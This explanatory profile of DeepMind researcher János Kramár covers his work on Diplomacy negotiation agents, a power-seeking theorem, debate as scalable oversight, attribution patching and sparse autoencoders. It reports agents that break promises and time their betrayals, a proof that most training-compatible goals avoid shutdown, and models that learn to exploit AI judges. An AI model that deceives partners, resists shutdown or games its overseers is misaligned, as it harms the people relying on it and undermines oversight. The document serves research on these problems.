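# János Kramár on sparse autoencoders, attribution patching and their limits for interpretability

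## Career, and research on agents and how to oversee them, 2010 to 2024

János Kramár is a researcher at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. His later work is on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. His earlier papers cover agents that negotiate in a board game, the mathematics of why a trained agent might avoid shutdown, and ways for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger AI system.

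Most of Kramár's early biography comes from *Janos Kramar*, a short undated profile by the Future of Life Institute. Kramár took a master's degree in statistics at Harvard and in 2010 was a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe advanced AI. Kramár later organised the Boston MIRIx workshops, local meetings on the same kind of problem. The profile also lists a bronze medal at the 2004 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, includes Kramár on its *Past Volunteers* page.

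Kramár is also an alumnus of Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal. His alumni page, Mila's *János Kramár*, lists one paper, "Zoneout", which appeared at a 2017 conference. It concerns recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a set of numbers from each step to the next. At each step, Zoneout makes a random few of those numbers keep their previous values. This noise helps the network generalise, and copying old values preserves information over long sequences better than deleting them would.

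Kramár then worked with colleagues at DeepMind, and nearly all of the public record consists of co-authored papers and posts. ML Anthology's page *Kramár, János* has eight entries from 2017 to 2024, with one paper listed twice. Every paper has at least six authors, and Kramár is first author of none of them, though the list omits the Diplomacy paper discussed below, on which Kramár is first author. Author order roughly indicates who did most of the work but not who holds which opinion, so each paper's conclusions belong to its team.

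### Negotiation and broken promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a game for seven players on a map of Europe. Units have equal strength, so taking a defended province usually requires support from a second unit, often another player's. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives the simplest case, in which a Red unit and a Blue unit both try to enter Paris and neither succeeds until another Red unit supports the first. Players talk before each round and then all move at once, and they don't have to keep their promises.

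In 2020 a DeepMind team that included Kramár had built agents for the version of the game without talking. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, gave those agents a way to make deals. Kramár is the first of eight authors. A deal, or contract, limits what two agents may do on the next turn, and the team tried two procedures for reaching one:

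- Under Mutual Proposal the only contract on offer is peace. Neither side may attack the other's units or supply centres (the provinces that decide the game), or help anyone else to do so. The contract holds if both sides propose it.
- Under Propose-Choose each agent may offer every other agent one contract that fixes all the moves both of them will make. Each agent then picks a single contract from those it has made or received, and a deal exists only where two agents pick the same one.

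To value a contract, an agent simulates the next turn many times with and without it, and uses a trained network to estimate each player's chance of winning from the resulting positions. Under Propose-Choose, it ranks contracts by the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory that multiplies the two sides' gains over what each could expect without the deal. The rule favours contracts that the other side has a reason to accept. If two players would each win 10% of the time without a deal, a contract that raises their chances to 16% and 11% scores 6 × 1 = 6. One that raises both to 13% scores 3 × 3 = 9 and ranks higher, although the total gain is smaller.

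When contracts were binding, negotiating agents won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones under Propose-Choose, and up to 56% more often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators.

The team then let agents break their contracts. A "Conditional Deviator" signs contracts as other agents do, assumes that its partner will comply, and breaks the contract whenever it would gain by doing so in its simulations. Such agents won two to three times as often as the honest negotiators. Cutting off communication with a contract-breaker reduced that advantage, but punishment worked better. Once betrayed, a "Sanctioning Agent" no longer maximises just its own chance of winning, but that chance minus the betrayer's. When Sanctioning Agents were in the majority, they won more often than the deviators.

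The team also tuned a deviator to wait for a good moment to defect against six sanctioning agents. It defected only when the immediate gain was above one threshold and the other agents' power to retaliate was below another. This "Learned Deviator" kept 99.8% of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose, and won only 1.7% and 1.0% more often than the sanctioning agents. When it defected, it did so late, on average at turn 82 or 93 in games that lasted 101 or 110 turns.

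Sanctions made the agent almost completely honest, but only as long as breaking promises left it worse off. Punishing others also hurts the punisher, and Kramár and colleagues found that the arrangement is not fully stable: a population of sanctioning agents is only near an equilibrium, with some incentive to stop sanctioning. They also held the underlying networks fixed and used very simple contracts, so the percentages apply to this set-up and are weak evidence about negotiation in natural language.

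### A theorem about avoiding shutdown

The Learned Deviator behaves well for 80 turns and then misbehaves, a small example of the general difficulty that good behaviour in observed situations is compatible with many different goals. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) proved a theorem about a version of this difficulty in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Victoria Krakovna, the first author, is also at DeepMind. A forum version of the paper credits Kramár with shorter proofs that replaced Krakovna's, one of the few records of who contributed what.

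Alex Turner and co-authors had earlier proved that under most reward functions, an agent does better by keeping its options open, and shutdown leaves it with none. But training is supposed to shape an agent's goals towards what the developers want, so Krakovna and Kramár ask how far the earlier result still holds for only the goals that fit the training.

Their agent moves among a finite set of states, and its goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the trained agent takes the best available action in every state it visited during training. Very different goals can meet this condition. In the video game CoinRun, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin"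 and "reach the end" both belong to the set. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the agent is in a state it never encountered in training, where one action shuts it down. Shutdown leads to a final state that the agent visits once, with reward T. There is also a *recurrent state*, one to which the agent can keep returning, with reward R. Let V be the expected number of visits to the recurrent state, with later visits discounted. V grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so V is greater than 1 when γ is close enough to 1.

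1. Shutdown is worth γT. Going to the recurrent state and coming back to it repeatedly is worth at least γRV.
2. If shutdown is the best choice, then γT ≥ γRV > γR, and so T is larger than R.
3. Swap the two rewards. Shutdown is now worth γR and the recurrent state at least γTV, which is more than γT and therefore more than γR. The agent no longer chooses shutdown.
4. Training never reached either state, so the swapped reward function fits the training data exactly as well as the original did.

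If n reachable recurrent states meet the condition on V, each goal that favours shutdown has n swaps of this kind, and no two swaps give the same goal. Goals that avoid shutdown therefore outnumber goals that favour it by at least n to 1, so their share is at least n/(n+1).

With n = 9, shutdown can be the best choice only if its reward exceeds those of all nine recurrent states. If ten different rewards are assigned at random to the ten states, shutdown gets the largest one time in ten, so at least 90% of the goals avoid it. The real share may well be higher. If γ = 0.9 and the agent can enter a recurrent state at once and never leave, V is 10, and shutdown's reward must be ten times that state's to make shutdown worth choosing.

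Krakovna and Kramár list their assumptions openly:

- the agent learns a goal during training;
- that goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set;
- the states and the actions are finite in number;
- no reward is negative;
- the discount factor is high;
- the agent cannot get from the new state to any state it saw in training.

The first two matter most. The proof counts goals, and only the random draw turns that count into a probability that a given agent avoids shutdown.

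Turner, whose theorems the proof extends, disputed this point in the comments on the forum version. In Turner's view, a reward function in reinforcement learning is a tool for updating a network, and there is little reason to expect the network to end up with a goal drawn from the compatible set. Turner gave the example of a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay in the top-right corner region. A random member of the compatible set could reward anything in a new maze, such as reaching the bottom-left square. The actual network tended to head for the top right and look for cheese once there, as one would guess from what training had reinforced. Turner accepted that avoiding shutdown follows from the assumptions, but thought the assumptions improbable and so little support for the claim that networks will seek power. Turner still considered power-seeking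 reasonably likely on other grounds.

Krakovna agreed that learning a goal from the set is a strong assumption, and added that the result was about standard reinforcement learning, not language models. Krakovna also conceded that one cannot predict from the set how a network generalises, and claimed only that most of the candidate goals may favour staying on even when one cannot say which of them an agent has. Krakovna thought the maze network's "motivations" would count as training-compatible goals under a broader definition and would probably lead to some power-seeking too. The claim about power-seeking is a guess, since the theorem does not cover the broader definition.

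A second criticism concerns what the theorem would establish even if the mathematics is correct. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an existential risk requires agents likely to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and that theorems of this kind fall well short of showing this. Thorstad focuses on Turner's 2021 model, but lists Krakovna and Kramár's theorem among its successors and expects many of the objections to apply to them too. The first objection is that avoiding shutdown is different from seeking control over people. The second is that the result depends on modelling shutdown as a single dead end. If shutdown is replaced with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, the same counting shows that most agents would go in and stay. The third is that we can infer little about an agent from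 the fact that most rearrangements of its values favour some action, because training need not make those rearrangements likely.

The first objection applies in full to Krakovna and Kramár, whose theorem covers shutdown but not conquest. They partly answer the third by excluding every goal that conflicts with training, but outside the training states their argument still relies on counting rearrangements. Tarsney is more sympathetic to the general idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), but faults the existing theorems, including this one, for assuming too much about agents' goals and circumstances. Tarsney then proves in a more general setting that power is useful for most goals. However, one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals, so the result predicts most for agents with a real chance at near-absolute power. On balance, the 2023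 theorem is a sound conditional statement, and the dispute is over whether real training ever satisfies the condition.

### Weak judges and strong debaters

If many goals fit the same training, better training signals would help exclude the bad ones. But supplying those signals becomes hard once the AI system knows more than its supervisor. Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*. One proposal, from 2018, is debate, in which two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides, in the hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth.

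Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this using language models both to argue and to judge. Kramár is third of eleven authors. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small Gemma 7B. Each question had two possible answers, and the team compared three main procedures. In *direct answering*, the judge decides alone. In *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer that the experimenters assign, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may question the model. In *debate*, two models argue opposite sides, by default for three rounds.

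Earlier experiments with language models had relied mainly on one reading task in which the debaters could see a text and the judge could not. Debate might help on that task only because it gives the judge quotations from the text. Kenton and colleagues therefore used nine tasks of three types. In the *extractive* tasks, the debaters can see an article that the judge cannot. In the *closed* tasks, which include mathematics, logic and science questions, everyone sees the same material, but the judge is less able than the debaters. One *multimodal* task adds images.

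Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every type of task. The team acknowledges that consultancy is a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and nobody contradicts it. On extractive tasks, where the article is hidden from the judge, judges were also more accurate after debate than when they answered directly without the article, except for Gemma 7B, which gained nothing. They were most accurate when they could read the article themselves.

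On closed tasks, debate improved GPT-3.5's accuracy by a statistically significant margin and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro's. It made Gemma 7B less accurate. It also made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate when that model judged debaters of its own strength. On the multimodal task, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly.

When the consultant could choose its own side, judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong, so training on their judgments would reinforce the model's mistakes. When an opponent argued the other side, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but trusted the right ones somewhat less.

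The team also read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. Eleven of the twelve errors on formal logic came from the judge's own faulty reasoning, even though the honest debater had often already pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) focus on that failure in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They studied code and logic puzzles in which the judge sees everything, one model proposes a solution, and a critic can agree or disagree. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and judges summarised its objections rather than checking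 them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but this pattern could plausibly explain why the closed-task results of 2024 were so uneven.

The 2024 study also used no human judges and involved no training, gaps that its authors acknowledge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. Results for AI judges were again mixed, with a gain for GPT-5.2 and an apparent loss for Claude Sonnet 4. Language models may therefore be poor stand-ins for human judges, at least on this question.

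Kenton and co-authors tested debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They compared it with ordinary training on an AI judge's verdicts, where the model eventually learns to exploit the judge and accuracy collapses. Debate training prevented the collapse and reached a higher peak accuracy. These results are more favorable to debate than any in the 2024 paper, but the experiments used tasks with checkable answers, and oversight matters most for tasks without them.

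### Inside a language model

All of this research evaluates a system by its behavior, while Kramár's interpretability work examines the computation inside it. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the *residual stream*. The model is a stack of *layers*, each of which reads the residual stream and adds its output to it. Within a layer, *attention heads* carry information from one position to another, so the vector at "she" can include information about a person named earlier in the sentence. *Neurons* are simpler units that each compute one number from the vector at one position. An *activation* is the number or numbers computed at one of these internal points for a given input, such as a neuron's value, a head's output, or the residual stream after a certain layer. Activations change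 with the input, whereas the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same.

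## Attribution patching: finding the parts of a model behind a behaviour, 2023 to 2024

To explain how a language model does something, researchers first have to find the parts of the model that are responsible. Kramár contributed to two projects in 2023 that showed how slow this search could be.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. They found "correct letter" heads, which are attention heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the labels A, B, C and D and copy the right one to the output. They did not study the neurons in depth and treated each layer of them as a single part. They patched (a test explained below) only 45 parts, which they chose by *direct effect*, meaning what a part adds to the output through the residual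 stream, excluding anything it changes in later layers. The paper credits Kramár with extensively redesigning the code to handle large models.

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to explain how the open model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. After layer 6, a linear classifier could read the sport from the residual stream at the end of the athlete's name. But several layers of neurons shared the lookup, and the team could not trace it to particular neurons. Kramár took part in the two-week sprint that started the project and helped write and maintain its infrastructure.

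The Chinchilla team suggested that later work should examine single neurons, or groups of them, instead of whole layers. A large model has millions of neurons, so this required a much faster test.

### Activation patching and what it costs

*Activation patching* is the standard test of whether a part matters. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Tom Lieberum and colleagues set out to speed it up. Kramár was the research lead, and Lieberum was the other core contributor. In one of their examples, the *clean* prompt gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country. The *noise* prompt replaces Barcelona with Beijing, which changes the right answer from "Spain" to "China".

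Researchers run the model on both prompts and store the activations. They then run the clean prompt again, but replace one component's activation with its value from the Beijing prompt and let the rest of the model continue as usual. The change in the output is that component's effect:

effect of n = L(clean prompt, with n set to its noise value) − L(clean prompt)

Here n is the component, or *node*, and L is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to "Spain". If the replacement lowers that probability from 90% to 30%, the loss rises by ln 3, or about 1.1, and the node evidently carries some information about the city. The team measures the node's importance by the size of the effect, ignoring its sign.

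Patching each node takes a separate run of the model, or *forward pass*. A neuron counts as a separate node at each token position, so Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a 1,024-token prompt. At a thousand forward passes a second, patching all of them would take a month for one pair of prompts.

### Estimating every effect at once

*Attribution patching* (AtP) replaces these billions of runs with an estimate. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when an activation changes slightly. A single *backward pass*, a standard step in training neural networks, gives the gradient for every activation in the model. A first-order Taylor expansion then treats the loss as a straight line starting from the clean activation:

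L(noise value) ≈ L(clean value) + (noise value − clean value) × gradient

If we subtract L(clean value) from both sides, the left side is the effect that activation patching measures, and the right side is its estimate, the change in activation times the gradient. If a neuron's activation falls from 3 to 1 and the gradient is 0.2, the estimated effect is −2 × 0.2 = −0.4. If the node is a vector, we multiply entry by entry and add the results. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many nodes there are.

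Attribution patching predates Kramár's paper. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* described it in 2022 as an unfinished project from the AI company Anthropic and gave much of the credit to Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume. Researchers had also used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to prune. For the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimated that attribution patching would be 30,000 times faster than patching each head separately at each position. Patching 1,200 heads at 100 positions takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes about as much computation as four.

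Nanda recommended using attribution patching to generate hypotheses, then testing them more rigorously. Kramár and colleagues follow this approach by ranking nodes by estimated effect, then running activation patching on those at the top. This second step, *verification*, exposes unimportant nodes that the estimate ranked too high, but it misses important nodes ranked too low to be checked. The paper therefore focuses mainly on these false negatives.

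### Two ways to miss an important node

Attribution patching is inaccurate when the loss is far from linear, often because of attention. An attention head compares a *query* vector at one position with a *key* vector at each position it can read, giving each position a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, which determine how much the head takes from each position. If only one key changes, its weight follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends.

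Suppose a key's score relative to the others is 6 on the clean prompt and −1 on the noise prompt. The sigmoid falls from 0.998 to 0.269, a change of −0.73. But its slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a change of −0.017 over a fall of 7. The estimate is about 42 times too small, so a key that controls most of the head's attention can look irrelevant. Researchers call such attention *saturated*.

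The other failure is cancellation. A node can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.98. The total is 0.02, which may be large compared with the effects of most other nodes. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 2%, that effect becomes −0.9996 and the estimated total is 0.0004, a fiftieth of the true value. Understating it by 2% would make the estimate about twice the true value, which does little harm because verification would reveal the error.

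### The two corrections in AtP*

For queries and keys, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the computation after them. In the saturation example, the corrected estimate multiplies the true change in the attention weight, −0.73, by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight.

Done naively, correcting the keys takes computation that grows with the cube of the prompt's length. The team reduced this to the square of the length by using the fact that when one key's score changes, the other attention weights keep the same proportions to each other, so a single scaling factor updates them all. Correcting every query and key then takes less computation than two forward passes.

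The team proposes *GradDrop* to address cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This removes every path that runs through the layer, so if the layer carried the negative half of a cancelling pair, the positive half is no longer cancelled. GradDrop adds up the sizes of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, since dropping the node's own layer always gives zero.

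Suppose a model has 11 layers and the whole indirect effect of −0.98 passes through one later layer. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, dropping the node's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other nine gives 0.0004 as before. The sum divided by 10 is about 0.10. This is five times the true effect of 0.02, but it moves the node up the list, and verification can then measure the effect properly.

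GradDrop needs one backward pass for each layer of the model, or roughly half as many if one reuses intermediate results. AtP* is attribution patching with both corrections.

Limited evidence suggests that cancellation causes the misses. The team highlights three of the missed neurons that GradDrop recovered in one experiment. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if most of the direct effect cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain why it was missed.

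### Tests on Pythia

The team tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In some experiments the nodes were neurons. In others they were the queries, keys, values (the information that a head copies) and outputs of attention heads. Besides the Barcelona prompts, the team used a sentence in which Michael gives a drink to Jessica, a pair of unrelated snippets of text, and two larger sets of 100 and 120 prompt pairs. They compared attribution patching with four baselines:

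- Iterative: patch the nodes one at a time in random order.
- Subsampling: patch random sets of nodes, and compare the average effect of sets that contain a given node with that of sets that do not.
- Blocks: patch fixed groups of nodes, then go through the most influential groups node by node.
- Hierarchical: do the same with small groups nested inside larger ones.

Subsampling, Blocks and Hierarchical all assume that the effects of nodes patched together roughly add up.

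The measure is the *cost of verified recall*, the number of forward passes needed to make the estimates and then verify nodes in ranked order until all the most important ones are found. Suppose a method uses 3 passes for its estimates and ranks the ten most important nodes within its top 50. Finding all ten then takes up to 53 passes, while a perfect ranking would take 10.

Plain attribution patching needed clearly less compute than all four baselines, and AtP* improved on it by finding important nodes it had missed. For queries and keys on the Barcelona prompts, most of the improvement came from recomputing attention. For neurons, the improvement on the worst misses came from GradDrop. Both versions were only somewhat less effective on the unrelated snippets, so the method does not seem to depend on carefully matched prompts.

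GradDrop was not always worth the extra compute. Someone who wants only the top few nodes has to run all the extra backward passes before verifying anything, and gains nothing if attribution patching had not missed an important node. On a summary score that gives similar weight to finding a few nodes and finding thousands, attribution patching with only the attention correction therefore did better than full AtP*. GradDrop also helped less on the larger sets of prompts, because cancellation depends on the exact prompts and a node missed on one pair usually shows up on another.

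Kramár and colleagues recommend full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they suggest adding only the attention correction to attribution patching for attention nodes, and using plain attribution patching for neurons.

### How large a missed node could be

AtP* can still miss important nodes, so the team added a statistical check on the nodes outside its top ranks. They patched many random sets of nodes and estimated each node's effect by taking the average effect of the sets that contained it and subtracting the average effect of the sets that did not.

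Next they choose a threshold, say 0.1, and test the hypothesis that a node's true effect is at least that large for each remaining node. If they can reject the hypothesis for every node at the 1% level, they can say with 99% confidence that no missed node has an effect of 0.1 or more. The bound is the lowest threshold at which they can reject it for every node, and more samples usually lower it.

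In one experiment, attribution patching had missed a node with a large effect, and the bound settled near that node's true effect fairly early. In another, with no large miss, the bound kept falling as samples accumulated. The check gives an upper limit on the size of any missed effect without patching every node. It assumes that effects roughly add up and that the measurements are close to normally distributed. The authors found the second assumption mostly reasonable on inspection but, for anyone who doubts it, suggest a test that takes more computation.

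### Limits of the results

The team tested so few prompts because they had to patch every node to know which ones were most important. They expect the results to carry over to other model families but did not check. They also patched from the noise prompt into the clean one. When they tested AtP* in the opposite direction, which many researchers use, it did notably worse on one task, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

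Neurons may also be the wrong parts to look at, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Kramár and his co-authors acknowledge growing evidence that meaningful units are directions across many neurons, such as those that sparse autoencoders find. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes a case for neurons.

More fundamentally, the patching effect, which the paper treats as the truth, is itself an imperfect measure of importance. When researchers disable one component, later ones sometimes compensate. Kramár and others had shown this "hydra effect" in a 2023 paper. As a result, a component that normally contributes a lot to the output can have a small patching effect. Averaging can also hide importance, since a node that responds only to the name "Jessica" may matter a great deal on a few prompts but have little average effect.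 AtP* estimates the results of patching, so even a perfectly accurate estimate would have these problems.

### Newer methods, 2024 to 2026

While Kramár's team was working on single nodes, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) applied the same approximation to the connections between nodes. Their method, presented in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, beat the existing automatic methods for finding circuits, the subnetworks behind a behaviour. In *MIB*, a later benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found that attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to mask out did best at locating circuits.

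Much of the later research changes the gradient. A popular variant, EAP-IG, averages it over several points between the two inputs (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026), which addresses saturation differently from AtP*. If the attention score from the earlier example is 6, 2.5 and −1 at three such points, the average slope predicts a change of −0.63, close to the true −0.73. Each point requires an extra backward pass. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses EAP-IG throughout because it is more accurate than plain attribution patching.

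Relevance patching, which Jafari and colleagues introduced in *RelP* (2025), takes about as much compute as plain attribution patching. It replaces the gradient with coefficients from rules that pass credit for an output back through the network. *RelP* reports that this agrees more closely with activation patching.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, criticise AtP* more directly. They find that most of the error comes from curvature in the rest of the network's response to a patch, rather than curvature at the patched component. The two kinds of curvature differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. They consider AtP* incomplete because it corrects only the local kind. Their own method adds a second-order term that measures how the gradient changes in the direction of the patch. A version that applies this term in five steps cut the error by up to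 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

The criticism applies to the attention correction, which recomputes one step and treats everything after it as linear. It applies less to GradDrop, which changes how the gradient passes through later layers. A second-order term can't always replace the exact calculation either. In the saturation example, it improves the estimate only from −0.017 to −0.077, because the curve is nearly flat at the starting point. Splitting the patch into two steps brings the estimate to −0.63. The two approaches correct different errors and could plausibly work together.

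Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the fact that many of the method's errors on a prompt have the same sign. They patch a small sample of nodes, take the median error, and shift all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time verifying the largest estimates.

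These gains are hard to compare with the AtP* results because the goals differ. Zhang and colleagues want accurate effect sizes for all nodes, while Kramár and colleagues wanted the most important nodes near the top of a list and presented no evidence on how accurate their effect sizes were. AtP* remains a reasonable choice for finding those nodes on a single pair of prompts, provided that exact patching follows. The newer methods have better evidence that their effect sizes are accurate.

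All forms of patching still need a suitable second prompt. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, point out that such a prompt is often hard to construct for a real failure, such as a mistake in an agent's task of more than 12,000 tokens. They instead use relevance rules to examine why the model preferred a wrong token to a right one on the same prompt, but their strict criteria left a usable pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark.

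## Building sparse autoencoders, 2024

Attribution patching can rank millions of neurons, but a top-ranked neuron may still be hard to explain if it is *polysemantic*, meaning it responds to unrelated things. In 2024 Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked on *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), another way to divide up an activation. They published two improved designs and then a large free collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models.

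### Why neurons mix concepts

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) describe in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. On this view, a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and has far more concepts than an activation has numbers. An activation in the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so at most 3,584 directions can be at right angles to one another. Many more can fit if they overlap slightly, and the overlap causes little interference as long as few concepts are active at once. Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the example of a model that needs the concept of relativity for a question about Einstein and the concept of eggs for a text about omelettes, but rarely needs both together.

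If this is right, a neuron is one axis of the space, and many concepts have a component along it. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still calls superposition a hypothesis. Rajamanoharan and colleagues think SAEs could be useful even if the hypothesis is false, provided they split activations into a few understandable parts without losing much information.

### How an SAE works

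An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of latent strengths f, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an approximate activation x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or has a positive strength. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. If only latents 12 and 907 are on, with strengths 3 and 0.5, the reconstruction is 3 times latent 12's direction plus 0.5 times latent 907's direction, plus the constant b_dec.

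Researchers find out what each latent stands for by looking at the text on which it is active, because nobody specifies this in advance. One latent in DeepMind's announcement is active on idioms, such as "hit the nail on the head".

The standard training loss in early 2024 had two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the latent strengths)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the *L1 penalty*, favours solutions with few active latents, and λ sets its weight. A larger λ gives a lower L0 and a worse reconstruction. Twenty active latents are easier to read than 200, but they explain less of what the model does if they leave out much of the activation. Researchers therefore train several SAEs of each design with different values of λ and compare the designs' reconstructions at the same L0.

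To measure the quality of a reconstruction, the team puts it into the model in place of the real activation and sees how much worse the model predicts text. In one of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' tests, on layer 20 of Gemma 7B, an SAE with an L0 of 27.8 raised the model's loss from 2.54 to 3.03. Replacing the activation with zeros raised it to 19.59. The SAE avoided 97% of that increase, a figure known as *loss recovered*. The percentage is so high only because zeros do so much harm. A rise of 0.49 means that the model gives the correct next token, on a geometric average, only about 62% of the probability it gave before. The team's later papers use the rise in loss as their main measure.

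L0 and reconstruction quality are both proxies, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses to check an SAE's dictionary against. In April 2024 Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* acknowledged that the team had no really good way to compare two SAEs except slow manual analysis. It also showed that the standard comparison can mislead. The team kept the dictionaries of several SAEs for a one-layer model but replaced the encoders with a slower search for the best few latents. The dictionary from an SAE with an L0 of 99 did best even when the search could use far fewer than 99 latents. The SAE that scores best at a low L0 may therefore not have the best dictionary.

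### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also has a side effect. It should only decide which latents are on, but it charges for strength, so it makes active latents too weak. Suppose an activation contains one concept with a true size of 1, the SAE has exactly the right direction for it, and λ is 0.4. If the latent has strength a, the loss is

(1 − a)² + 0.4a

At a = 1 the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0.4. At a = 0.8 the error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.32, for a total of 0.36, which is the minimum. The SAE therefore understates the concept by 20%, an effect called *shrinkage*. In this simple case the penalty subtracts the same amount, λ/2, from every latent, so a concept of size 5 loses 4% and one of size 0.2 disappears.

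Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to correct the shrinkage after training by freezing the directions of an ordinary SAE and training only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap between the ordinary SAE and their new design remained, so the L1 penalty had evidently led to worse directions as well.

### Gated SAEs

The new design, the Gated SAE of April 2024, gives the encoder two paths. The *gate* decides whether each latent is on, and the *magnitude path* computes how strong it is. The encoder multiplies the two results:

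f = [W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] × ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Two separate matrices would double the size of the encoder, so the paths share their directions: each latent's row of W_mag is its row of W_gate multiplied by one learned factor. Sharing them this way adds only two parameters per latent to an ordinary SAE, and it worked slightly better than separate matrices.

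The sparsity penalty should now apply only to the gate, but the gate's output jumps from 0 to 1, which gives training no useful slope to follow. The team therefore applies the L1 penalty to the gate's value before the jump, counting only positive values. They also add an *auxiliary loss*, which penalizes the decoder's errors in reconstructing the activation from those same positive values. Without it, nothing in the loss would push the gate to open when a latent is needed. The auxiliary loss uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it trains the gate without changing the dictionary. Results got worse when the team let it change the dictionary too.

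They tested the design on Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 7B and a one-layer model, using activations from neuron layers, attention layers and the residual stream. Because the auxiliary loss makes each training step take up to 50% more compute, they gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to compensate. At many sites the Gated SAEs still needed only half the L0 for the same loss recovered, and shrinkage almost disappeared. The paper's main text reports an improvement at every site, but the appendix mentions one exception in Gemma 7B.

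Better reconstruction would be of little use if the latents became harder to understand. Kramár designed and analysed a blinded study to test whether they did, which Tom Lieberum implemented. The study covered 342 latents, half from each kind of SAE. Raters saw them in random order, without knowing which kind each came from, and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each was interpretable. Kramár's analysis paired ratings by the same person for the same model, layer and site, to control for some raters being stricter than others.

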